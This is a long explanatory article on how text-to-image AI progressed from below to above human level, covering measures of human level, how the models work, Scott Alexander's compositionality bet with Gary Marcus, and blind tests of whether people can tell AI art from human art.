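# How AI image generation went from below to above human level, and whether other creative skills follow the same curve

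## What it means for AI to pass human level at a creative skill

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Few people outside research paid attention to these systems before 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all came out within months of one another. They made attractive pictures but often arranged the objects wrongly, so a prompt for a red cube on top of a blue one could return the reverse. Progress since then has been fast enough to settle a three-year bet on this problem, and some people who think about the future of AI now see image generation as a possible case of machines quickly overtaking people at a creative skill.

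The human range on any task is the span from what an untrained person can do to what the best person can do. The crossing time is the number of years AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to above the top. If the crossing time is short, employers, regulators and safety researchers have little time to learn from a system that is good enough to be useful before one better than any person arrives.

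Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a well-known argument for a short crossing time in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. He drew a line with a mouse on it, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot", then Einstein, with the last two almost touching and a lot of empty line to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by small adjustments to one design, whereas a chimpanzee has a different design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was shown the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used a similar chart, and people often attach both names to it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, adds hypothetical dates to the chart. An AI that reached mouse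 level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Alexander found this convincing until he saw contrary evidence from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that machines took decades to cross the human range in chess and other board games. It also explains why people with similar brains need not perform similarly. Every generation carries new harmful mutations, and a random fault can make a machine much worse by an amount that doesn't indicate how hard the machine was to design. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. The range seems especially wide in painting. The most accurate painters' work is hard to tell from a photograph, while AI Impacts suggests that some other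 people's is arguably hard to tell from a monkey's. The same page cautions against inferring much about the pace of AI from any of this, because people would vary a lot whether or not intelligence were easy to build.

In January 2023 a user called DragonGod asked on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* DragonGod had the impression that in mathematics, programming, fiction, music and art the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The history of AI seemed consistent with this, but DragonGod tentatively ("I guess") named generative art as a possible exception, where AI might have gone quickly from subhuman to "vastly superhuman". In a footnote, DragonGod measures the time from when the first artificial system reaches a minimal human level to when some system becomes superhuman, so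 a program that masters Go in a few hours of self-play doesn't count as a crossing of a few hours.

The remark about art is a single sentence without evidence, and little evidence existed at the time. But it's a good guess to test, and the discussion around it helps show what a test would need. One commenter objected that some of DragonGod's examples were circular, since it's no surprise that the median person can't do things we picked because only the best people can. Another attributed most of the gap to training, noting that a thousand years ago the median person could not write at all. That argument applies fairly well to drawing, which many adults gave up as children.

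In the most useful reply, on the LessWrong copy of the question, a commenter cites figures from 1935 by the psychologist David Wechsler. Where an ability has a true numerical scale, the best person in a thousand is surprisingly often only two or three times as good as the worst. The commenter couldn't explain this, but pointed out that output can still vary enormously if a piece of work depends on several abilities that multiply together. If an illustration depends on five abilities, and the best illustrator is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each, the results differ by 2.5 to the fifth power, or almost a hundredfold. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about the parts of a skill and DragonGod about the whole, and the crossing time would depend on which of the two a test measures.

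### Five measures of "human level"

Claims that AI has passed people at art conflate at least five different measurements. To separate them, suppose the owner of a small café asks a text-to-image model for a watercolour of a grey cat asleep on a stack of seven books, with a blue teapot to the left of the books. She gets back a lovely picture. The cat is asleep and the paint pools at the edges as it should, but there are six books instead of seven, and the teapot is on the right instead of the left.

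Parity means that judges cannot reliably tell AI work from human work. To test it, a researcher could mix pictures like this one with an equal number of watercolours by people and ask viewers to sort them. Guessing would get half right, so if viewers do little better, the model has reached parity. The café picture could easily pass, because viewers in such a test usually see no prompt and have no reason to count the books. Parity does not show that the AI work is better, and it always depends on which humans the model is compared with. Producing pictures that viewers confuse with those of weekend painters is a much lower standard than producing ones they confuse with those of the best watercolourists alive.

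In a blind preference test, viewers see two pictures without knowing who made either and choose the one they like more. If 60 out of 100 prefer the model's picture of a cat to an illustrator's, the model wins. A model could pass the parity test and lose this one, or win this one and fail the parity test, because viewers may spot a certain glossy look and like it anyway.

The café picture doesn't fully match its prompt. The owner wrote what researchers call a compositional prompt, one that specifies the properties of objects and how the objects relate to each other. By a rough count it sets seven conditions: the picture is a watercolour, the cat is grey, the cat is asleep, it is on a stack of books, there are seven books, there is a blue teapot, and the teapot is on the left. The picture meets five. It would score 71 percent on a test that gives partial credit and zero on one that requires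 every condition to be met. Both ways of grading are reasonable, which is one reason published scores for the same model can differ so much.

AI most clearly surpasses humans in breadth, speed and cost. The model can redo the cat as a woodcut, an oil painting and a photograph before an illustrator has finished a sketch, and hardly any human artist works well in all of those styles. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, or about 6,600 every second, and its fastest setting returns a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Models also differ on these measures. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared an OpenAI model and a Google model in four tests, from plain generation to montages of several reference pictures, and found that neither won all four and that their costs differed by up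 to a factor of two. These measures don't show whether a given picture is good.

The last measure is whether a paying client accepts the work. The café is called Seven Books, so the owner turns the picture down. She also wants the cat to look like her own cat, and to look the same on the menu and the window sign. She hadn't thought to mention this, but an illustrator would probably have asked.

So one picture can pass on parity, preference and breadth but fail on accuracy and acceptance. The reverse is also possible. A flat piece of clip art with seven books and the teapot in the right place would satisfy the prompt and might satisfy the owner, even if nobody was fooled by it or found it charming.

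Alexander suggests in his post that AI may spend little time at "human level" in any real sense. It may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average that falls within the human range. His example was the self-driving car of 2017, which had quick reflexes but trouble with ice. He still found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers answered that people only hold contests between humans and machines in fields where both have a chance, which seems to explain a good part of it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, makes a related argument against placing minds on a single scale. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one domain.

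How long image generation took to pass human level therefore depends on the measure and the starting point. In 2018 Nvidia's StyleGAN could produce a convincing photograph of a person who did not exist, which hardly any untrained person could draw, but it took no written instructions and did badly with complicated scenes. Measuring from StyleGAN to parity with humans gives a very different length of time from measuring until models can draw exactly the number of objects requested.

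### How a text-to-image model works

Why a model paints fur so well and miscounts books has a lot to do with how it produces a picture. The best-known systems of 2022 were diffusion models. Their training starts from a huge collection of images with captions, mostly from the web, and repeats a short exercise:

1. The training program takes an image and adds random noise to it, like the static on an old television.
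2. The model receives the noisy image and the caption and estimates the noise.
3. The program compares that estimate with the noise it really added, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the error shrinks.

After a very large number of training repetitions, the model is good at separating picture from noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. The model estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and they repeat this, often for a few dozen steps, until a picture is left. At each step, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference to push the image towards the prompt. A stronger push gives a closer match to the prompt but less variety. Stable Diffusion and many other systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which takes much less computing.

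Each run of this procedure begins from different static, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time, and another try takes seconds. No step counts objects or checks which one is on the left. The model relies only on the statistical link between captions and images, and people who caption a photograph of a cat on some books rarely say how many books there are.

Later systems combine image generation with a language model. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025) describes the main alternative to diffusion, the autoregressive model, which cuts an image into a sequence of tokens (small units from a fixed visual vocabulary) and predicts them in order, much as a language model predicts words. Because text and images are then both sequences of tokens, one model can handle both. OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model in March 2025, and *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*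 (2025) describes it as "reportedly" autoregressive. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the company's image models as "built on Gemini", its general-purpose language model.

Outside researchers have disagreed about how GPT-4o draws the final pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) concludes from experiments on the model's output that a language model lays out the image in an intermediate form and a diffusion component then renders it. *VTBench* (2025) favours an autoregressive design throughout, partly because GPT-4o tended to "restore" illegible text into readable language when told to copy it exactly. Both papers infer the design from the model's behaviour, and the hybrid design would be expected to produce the same mistake, since a language model reads the prompt in either case. The language model matters most for accuracy because it can interpret "seven books, teapot to the left" much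 better than a system that only links captions to pixels. Its learned expectations also help it produce a legible menu, but they interfere when the task is to copy an odd original exactly.

### Bounded tasks, open-ended tasks and selection

The café owner made two different requests. The first, for a single watercolour that matches one sentence, is a bounded task. The whole brief fits in a prompt, the result is one short piece of work that a person can judge at a glance, and another attempt takes little effort. The second, for a look for the café with her own cat drawn the same way on the menu, the sign and anything she adds later, is an open-ended task. It has many steps that depend on each other, the brief is incomplete, and judging the result takes time and skill. Some tasks fall between the two, but most paid creative work seems to be at least partly open-ended.

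Best-of-n selection, in which someone generates n attempts and keeps the best, works for bounded tasks but mostly not for open-ended ones. If the owner had asked for twenty cat pictures and kept the one with seven books and the teapot on the left, n would have been 20. Suppose the model gets her prompt right one time in ten and the attempts are independent. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 12 percent, so she has about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one correct picture. Photographers do much the same when they keep one frame from a roll. The practice is legitimate, but if a person picks the pictures for a blind test, the test measures that person's judgment as well as the model's ability.

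Dependent steps make success less likely. Suppose a project has twenty steps, the model gets each one right nine times in ten, and one bad step spoils the whole. The chance of a sound result is again 0.9 to the twentieth power, but this time the 12 percent is the chance of success. The client could generate several attempts at every step and keep the best, but someone would then have to inspect each step and know what a good one looks like. For a café owner without training in design, that may be the hardest part of the job.

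## A three-year bet on five difficult prompts, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 Scott Alexander was trying to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, but it kept putting details on the wrong objects. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, one of the results was half woman and half raven. He wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of these mistakes, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive, and the two bet $100 on who was right. Vitor believed the mistakes happened because the AI had no internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could solve it.

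Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image model that either of them could get access to and have it make ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts had at least one image that was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. The prompts asked for:

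1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
3. a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
4. an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
5. a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

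Each prompt specifies a style, a place and some relation between two or three things. Most also include a detail that is rare in real pictures, such as a fox wearing lipstick, a bell on a llama's tail or a red basketball.

Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and judge AI output, graded two of the five checks that followed.

| Date | Model | Grader | Score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
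| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 | Lipstick on the astronaut, a fox merged with an astronaut, a farmer outside the cathedral |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1/5 (cat) | Raven off the shoulder and without a key, no clear bell on the tail, no lipstick, no recognisable farmer |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2/5 (cat, farmer) | No key in the raven's mouth, no bell on the tail, no fox that was both held and in lipstick |
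| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 (cat, farmer, llama) | Raven picture not in stained glass, fox without lipstick |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5/5 | Nothing that the judges counted |

The September 2022 check took place because Alexander had already announced that he had won. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he reported that Google's Imagen passed on three prompts, Google's Parti on two and Stable Diffusion on none. Parti got a third prompt right on the eleventh image, one too late to count. Imagen did not allow images of people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead, a change Vitor later said he had never agreed to. Many readers thought the pictures weren't good enough, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his company's raters to look at them.

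Nine out of ten raters accepted the best picture of the cat. Only five accepted the best picture of the llama, partly because some doubted that the globe on its behind was a bell. Nobody accepted the fox or the farmer. Graders who know what a picture should contain may well see it even if it is missing, so Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick or a cathedral, and nobody said the bell was on the llama's tail.

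Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The one pass was hardly evidence of three months' progress, since Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet began. Twenty raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's and preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two.

By January 2024 the pictures looked much better, but the details were still wrong. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten. It got the farmer right in only two, mostly because the basketballs in the others looked orange. Alexander came close to a third pass with the fox. In one image it wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut was holding it, but the lipstick was hard to recognize. When Surge AI asked some of its workers to describe that picture without seeing the prompt, one saw a cherry in the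 fox's mouth and another saw a tongue.

Forecasters had expected Alexander to win by then. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, 85 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 90 percent. Prediction market users gave him 62 percent. Both forecasts depended on Chen's verdict, and some market users were furious with Chen. One miss doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since one in ten events forecast at 90 percent should not happen, and one more acceptable picture of the fox would have made them right. They may have judged the pace of progress fairly well but underestimated how strict a grader could be about details such as lipstick.

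Alexander couldn't reach Chen for another ruling in 2024, so the December score is his own judgment of someone else's pictures. He counted three passes, just enough to win, while a LessWrong user who tried the same model had counted four.

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o. All five came out right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he accepted the basketball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Surge AI's raters might have rejected that ball, but Alexander would still have won with four passes. Alexander wrote in his post that the winning model came out in May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced the feature on 25 March. A winning model was therefore available about 33 months after the bet began and more than two months before the deadline. Vitor wrote afterwards that he had been too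 pessimistic, but not by a lot, and the scores in the table support his claim that he would have won a two-year bet.

### What ten tries do to the odds

The bet used best-of-n selection, with n equal to ten. Suppose that all five prompts are equally hard, that every image has the same chance p of being right, and that the images succeed or fail independently. A prompt fails only if all ten images fail, so it passes with probability

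q = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

where the terms stand for exactly three passes, exactly four, and all five.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that gets one image in fifty right has a 5 percent chance of winning the bet, and a model that gets one in ten right has a 77 percent chance, although both would frustrate someone who just wanted a picture. With only one image per prompt, the same improvement in the chance of winning would require the share of correct images to rise from 18 to 65 percent. A pass-or-fail rule with retries therefore turns gradual progress into a jump, and the jump comes early, while most of the images are still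 wrong. The same would happen with any other skill scored this way.

But the assumption of equal difficulty is badly wrong. In January 2024 DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22 percent, and at that rate the formula gives it a better than 99 percent chance of winning. It lost because nine of the eleven were pictures of the cat. More correct pictures of the cat would not have helped, because the result depended on whether the model could get its third-easiest prompt right at all.

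Ten failures don't give a precise estimate of the true success rate either. A model that draws the fox correctly 7 percent of the time will fail all ten tries about half the time. One that draws the farmer correctly 20 percent of the time will fail all ten about one time in nine. So DALL-E 3 could plausibly have scored one or three with a new set of images. The images probably aren't independent, since a model that has learned to associate lipstick with people may make the same mistake in all ten, so extra tries help less than the formula implies.

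GPT-4o did far better than the rule required, getting all five prompts right on the first try. A model must be right about 87 percent of the time on each prompt to have even a 50 percent chance of doing that. Five pictures are a small sample, but a model near the 10 percent mark would almost never get them all right, so the underlying ability seems to have jumped too, some time between Imagen 3 and March 2025. GPT-4o was also the first model in the table with image generation built into a general-purpose language model, which fits Alexander's original guess about what was missing. At launch, OpenAI claimed it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, compared with about five to eight for other systems.

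### The argument over what the win meant

The bet was part of a longer argument between Alexander and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who doubts that systems like these will reach general intelligence by getting bigger. In *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a new model fails at something easy, a bigger model succeeds a year or two later, and Marcus moves on to something slightly harder. To illustrate this, Alexander retried questions that OpenAI's older language models had got wrong. A newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered five to seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and did about as well on six that the original GPT-3 had failed.

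In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on an objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. Alexander had retested only the questions that older models failed, so he could find improvements but never a question on which the newer model did worse. Marcus himself replied that he cared about general weaknesses, and that the particular sentences he used to expose them didn't matter much. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Despite the tone of their exchange, both men expected newer models to fix many of the known mistakes and Marcus to find new ones.

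The disagreement was about what this pattern means. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus had separated the question of whether a skilled user can coax a particular picture out of Imagen from the question of whether Imagen understands language deeply. A best-of-ten rule comes closer to testing the first. The choice of prompts also matters a lot. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave that model 14 deliberately hard prompts, and for five of them at least one image out of ten was fully satisfactory. The same model failed all five of Alexander's prompts. This could be bad luck, since a model that passes 5 prompts in 14 will fail five in a row about one time in nine, so a test of five prompts can't establish much.

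When Alexander announced his win in 2025, he said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data, and that a company can always produce extra training examples for a known weakness. He then asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

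Contamination probably doesn't explain the win, though it is a reasonable worry. Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. The model also drew a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, which one of Alexander's readers had suggested. The best evidence comes from Marcus's own side. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave GPT-4o 17 prompts that he had last tried on ChatGPT in November 2024. He allowed three attempts at each and explained the mistake after every failure. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the prompts in November, and by July 2025 only four of those still failed. Davis also retested the earlier successes, and none had become a failure, so his result avoids the flaw he had found in Alexander's. He had published these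 prompts before too, but it seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI was training a model specifically on requests such as a rabbit with four ears.

Alexander also gave a counterexample to his own claim. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper whose headline announced that he had won the bet. The fox was supposed to have a red basketball under its arm and, on its shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth. The model put the raven on a sort of shoulder almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Some readers got better pictures by first having ChatGPT rewrite the prompt in more detail, but Marcus would presumably call that coaxing.

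Alexander sees no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding. Models go from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and we call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. He suggests that GPT-4o failed on the fox for much the same reason that a person fails to follow a long instruction after hearing it once and having to remember it all. If so, a model that could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue should do better. Alexander admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison is a little odd because the prompt is available to the model the whole time.

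His explanation, which depends on the number of requirements in a prompt, is probably incomplete. A model that meets each requirement 95 percent of the time, independently, will get a prompt with six requirements right 74 percent of the time and a prompt with thirteen, about as many as Marcus's stage scene has, 51 percent of the time. Four failures in a row on the stage scene would then happen only about 6 percent of the time. Some of the prompts that still failed for Davis were also very short. He asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings, and the model gave it both kinds of wings. When he asked for a white bicycle with no wheels, the first attempt had a front wheel, and the chain was still wrong on the third.

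A request for a bicycle with no wheels contains few details for a model to forget. The model seems instead to have learned what bicycles look like so thoroughly that the word "no" has little effect. That supports Marcus's claim that these systems struggle with unusual pictures, though it doesn't show that the problem is permanent. Alexander can always answer that the patterns aren't deep enough yet, so it is hard to refute his general view about understanding with any one picture.

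Marcus's favourite example shows how quickly specific failures can go away. In 2022 Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut, and in *Image generation* Marcus found in June 2025 that Google's newer Imagen 4 still failed on all four attempts. In April 2026 someone asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle, and the picture has all four in the right order. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests models by asking for pelicans on bicycles, posted it on his blog. The astronaut has prehensile toes, and the model added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". This is one picture, and both the horse and the pelican were well-known tests by then, but stacking them was new. The prompt has much the same nested structure as the fox with its raven and key.

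Much longer prompts still cause trouble, at least for research systems. *Graph2Scene* (November 2026) compared several on prompts with many objects and relations, and reports that all of them left out objects, mixed up their properties and lost many of the relations. In 2025, Marcus predicted that failures obvious to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

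## Blind tests across styles: paintings, digital art, faces and photographs

The judges of Alexander's bet compared each picture with its prompt. Viewers in a blind test see only the picture, so a model that leaves out the raven's key can still do well. Researchers and bloggers have run such tests on paintings, sketches, digital art, faces and ordinary photographs. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent, and untrained viewers mostly score between 50 and 65. They scored 85 in one recent test of portraits, but much of the difference may be due to how the researchers chose the pictures.

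### Fifty pictures and 11,000 people

In autumn 2024 Alexander asked his readers to sort fifty pictures into human art and AI art. He had planned to use forty, with five human and five AI pictures in each of four styles: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. He expanded the test because AI artists sent him so many good pictures, and the final set had 24 human and 26 AI works. The human works included paintings by Gauguin, Klee and Basquiat. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports that about 11,000 people took the test, with a median score of 60 percent and a mean of 60.6.

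Someone guessing at random on 50 pictures would get 30 or more right about one time in ten, so one person's score of 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. But half of the participants scored at least that high, so as a group they could clearly tell the pictures apart to some extent. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed all 542,208 answers. People called the AI pictures human 42 percent of the time and the human pictures human 63 percent of the time, whereas the two figures would be equal at full parity.

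Alexander applied an easier standard, crediting Alan Turing with the rule that a machine passes if 30 percent of people mistake it for a human. His AI pictures passed comfortably. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) traces the figure to Turing's 1950 prediction about five-minute conversations at the end of the century, and notes that later interpretations set the threshold at 50 percent. The AI pictures fell just short of that threshold.

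Participants judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If each style had been split evenly between human and AI pictures, they would have called 75 percent of the nineteenth-century pictures human, but only 31 percent of the digital art. The only Impressionist picture by a human, Gauguin's *Entrance to the Village of Osny*, was also the only one they took for AI. Sixty percent thought AI had made Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, from 1827. Alexander suspected that they mistook the Greek letters on its temple for the gibberish that image models often produced.

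Judging by style makes sense outside the test. Until a few years ago, people had painted every Impressionist picture, and a lot of the AI art people notice online looks glossy and digital. But Alexander used nearly equal numbers of human and AI pictures within each style, so someone who called all the old-looking pictures human and all the digital ones AI would get about half of each group right. The same people would probably do better with the pictures they usually come across.

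The choice of pictures limits the result even more. Alexander excluded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and he mostly avoided the recognisable style of OpenAI's DALL-E. He also excluded human works that would have been easily identified as human, such as pictures with legible text, pop art, and tangled wrestling poses that AI mostly couldn't draw. According to his list of credits, two readers, Ryan Wise and Jack Galler, made 17 of the 26 AI pictures. Galler's included the most popular picture in the test and the AI picture that most people mistook for human.

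This is best-of-n selection with a large and unknown n. A skilled hobbyist in 2024 could evidently get pictures from these models that most people struggled to tell from good human art. The test doesn't show how many attempts the hobbyists threw away, or what an ordinary user would have got from the same models.

### How much better artists do

Professional artists scored 66 percent on average, and people who hated AI art scored 64. Professional artists who hated AI art scored 68, or about four more pictures out of fifty than the average participant. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared people by self-reported familiarity with art. The 379 respondents who called art their job or greatest passion got 67 percent right, and those with no familiarity with human art got 59. People who regularly made or critiqued AI images got 65, so experience with AI images helped nearly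 as much as experience with art.

Some people seem to be much better at this than average. Five participants got 49 out of 50, which an average participant, with a 60 percent chance on each picture, would do less than once in three billion tries. Alexander wrote that he didn't know enough mathematics to predict how the five would do on another test. As a rough estimate, someone who gets 90 percent right in the long run will score 49 or better about one time in thirty, so 150 people that skilled would produce about five such scores. The five may therefore be very good rather than nearly perfect. Some of them may also have had help, since Chen and colleagues point out that the data can't reveal repeat attempts and that some respondents may have seen discussions of the test first.

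*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) offers a better measure of expertise, because its AI pictures were closer to what the models ordinarily produce. The team, mostly from the University of Chicago, collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil or acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolour. They cropped out signatures with the artists' permission. They used a program to caption some of the works and gave the captions to five image generators, which made 350 pictures of similar subjects. Each participant judged 20 images. The researchers ignored "not sure" answers and any image the participant had seen before.

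| Judge | Number | Correct overall | Human works called AI | AI pictures called human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 177 | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Artists known for spotting AI | 13 | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive, a commercial detector | 1 program | 98% | 0% | 3% |

The general public did about as well in the Chicago study as Alexander's readers did on his carefully chosen pictures, but artists scored 75 percent, against 66 percent in Alexander's test. One explanation is that Alexander removed the kinds of flaws that artists look for, which other people weren't using much anyway. The comparison is loose because the artists in the Chicago study had volunteered through social media and could skip hard cases by answering "not sure", and Alexander's readers probably knew more about AI than most people.

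Professional artists were right about 82 percent of the cartoons but only 66 percent of the oil and acrylic paintings. The generator mattered at least as much as the style. The artists caught 84 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL but only 62 percent of those from Midjourney version 6. The 13 experts caught 87 percent of Midjourney's pictures but 65 percent of those from Adobe Firefly, then the newest of the big generators. The Firefly figure is based on a small number of judgments, but the program Hive also did worst on Firefly. Both the experts and Hive had presumably learned to recognize pictures from the models they had seen most, so they will likely need to learn again with every release.

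The experts also mislabeled about a fifth of the human works as AI, often because they had found a real mistake. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and the experts mistook the painter's carelessness for a machine's inconsistency. Looking for errors works only while machines make more of them than people do, or different ones. Hive never labeled a human work as AI in this test. Its score shows that the AI pictures still differed from human ones in consistent ways, even when most people couldn't see how.

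The way the question is asked can also change the score. Gajewska showed 46 Polish master's students pictures by DALL-E 2 and paintings by people. The students picked out the AI picture 75 percent of the time when they saw it beside a human painting, but they were right only 46 percent of the time when they saw one picture at a time.

Some of that gap is what statistics would predict. Suppose that every picture gives viewers an impression of how machine-made it looks, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the averages for AI and human pictures are d standard deviations apart. An unbiased viewer then gets

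single picture: Φ(d/2)  pair of pictures: Φ(d/√2)

of the answers right, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. A score of 75 percent on pairs gives a d of about 0.95, and so a score of about 68 percent on single pictures. The difference between that and 46 percent must come from something else, most likely the particular pictures. There were only three in the single-picture part, and one of them, a sad golden retriever in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper, fooled 78 percent of the students. Without the dog, the score would have been 59 percent.

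### What people like and who they think made it

Alexander also asked participants to name their favourite of the fifty pictures. The top two were AI-generated, as were six of the top ten. He worried that this might only reflect a love of Impressionism, because most of the Impressionist pictures were AI-generated. When he removed all the Impressionist pictures, the top two were by humans and four of the top ten were AI-generated.

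Top-ten lists exaggerate the preference. Chen and colleagues looked at all 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged who made it. AI pictures were 55.6 percent of the favourites and 52.2 percent of the other pictures that the same people had judged, a real but slight preference for AI. Favourites also reflect only the most appealing pictures in a set, so a few excellent AI pictures could produce this result even if people liked the typical human picture more.

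In the reanalysis, the people most hostile to AI art leaned slightly towards human work. AI had made 52 percent of the pictures, but 47 percent of this group chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 percent of the people who liked AI art most. Alexander had reported that even the 1,278 people who loathed AI art preferred it when they didn't know which was which. Their two most popular favourites were AI pictures, as were half of their top ten, but the reanalysis doesn't support the claim about the group as a whole.

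The main finding of the reanalysis is about what people believed. They called their own favourite human 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 54.6 percent of the time. To make sure that this wasn't just because some people say "human" a lot and some pictures look human to everyone, Chen and colleagues fitted the model

H = βF + a + g + e

to each judgment. H is 1 if the person called the picture human and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite. The term a stands for the person's general tendency to say "human", g for how human the picture looks to people in general, and e for everything else. The estimate of β was 0.221, so a picture was 22.1 percentage points more likely to get the answer "human" from someone whose favourite it was. The effect was almost the same for AI favourites (21.8 points) and human ones (22.4), and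 it was positive for all fifty pictures.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may think a person made it because they enjoy it. If the first explanation is right, the link between enjoyment and belief should be stronger among people who dislike AI art, and it was 24.8 points in the most hostile group against 16.6 in the most favourable. But two thirds of the link remained in the most favourable group, who had no obvious reason to mind AI art, and this fits the second explanation better. Participants named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may also have chosen from those they had already decided were human. Recognition of famous paintings doesn't explain the link, which was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with poems, where readers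 gave their ratings first.

The people who hated AI art were the best at detecting it overall, with 64 percent correct. But when their own favourite was an AI picture, only 20 percent of them realised it, partly because the AI pictures they liked tended to look human to everybody. Still, this complicates using these tests as evidence of parity. If people credit work they like to humans, a model could improve its score by making more likeable pictures that are no closer to human work.

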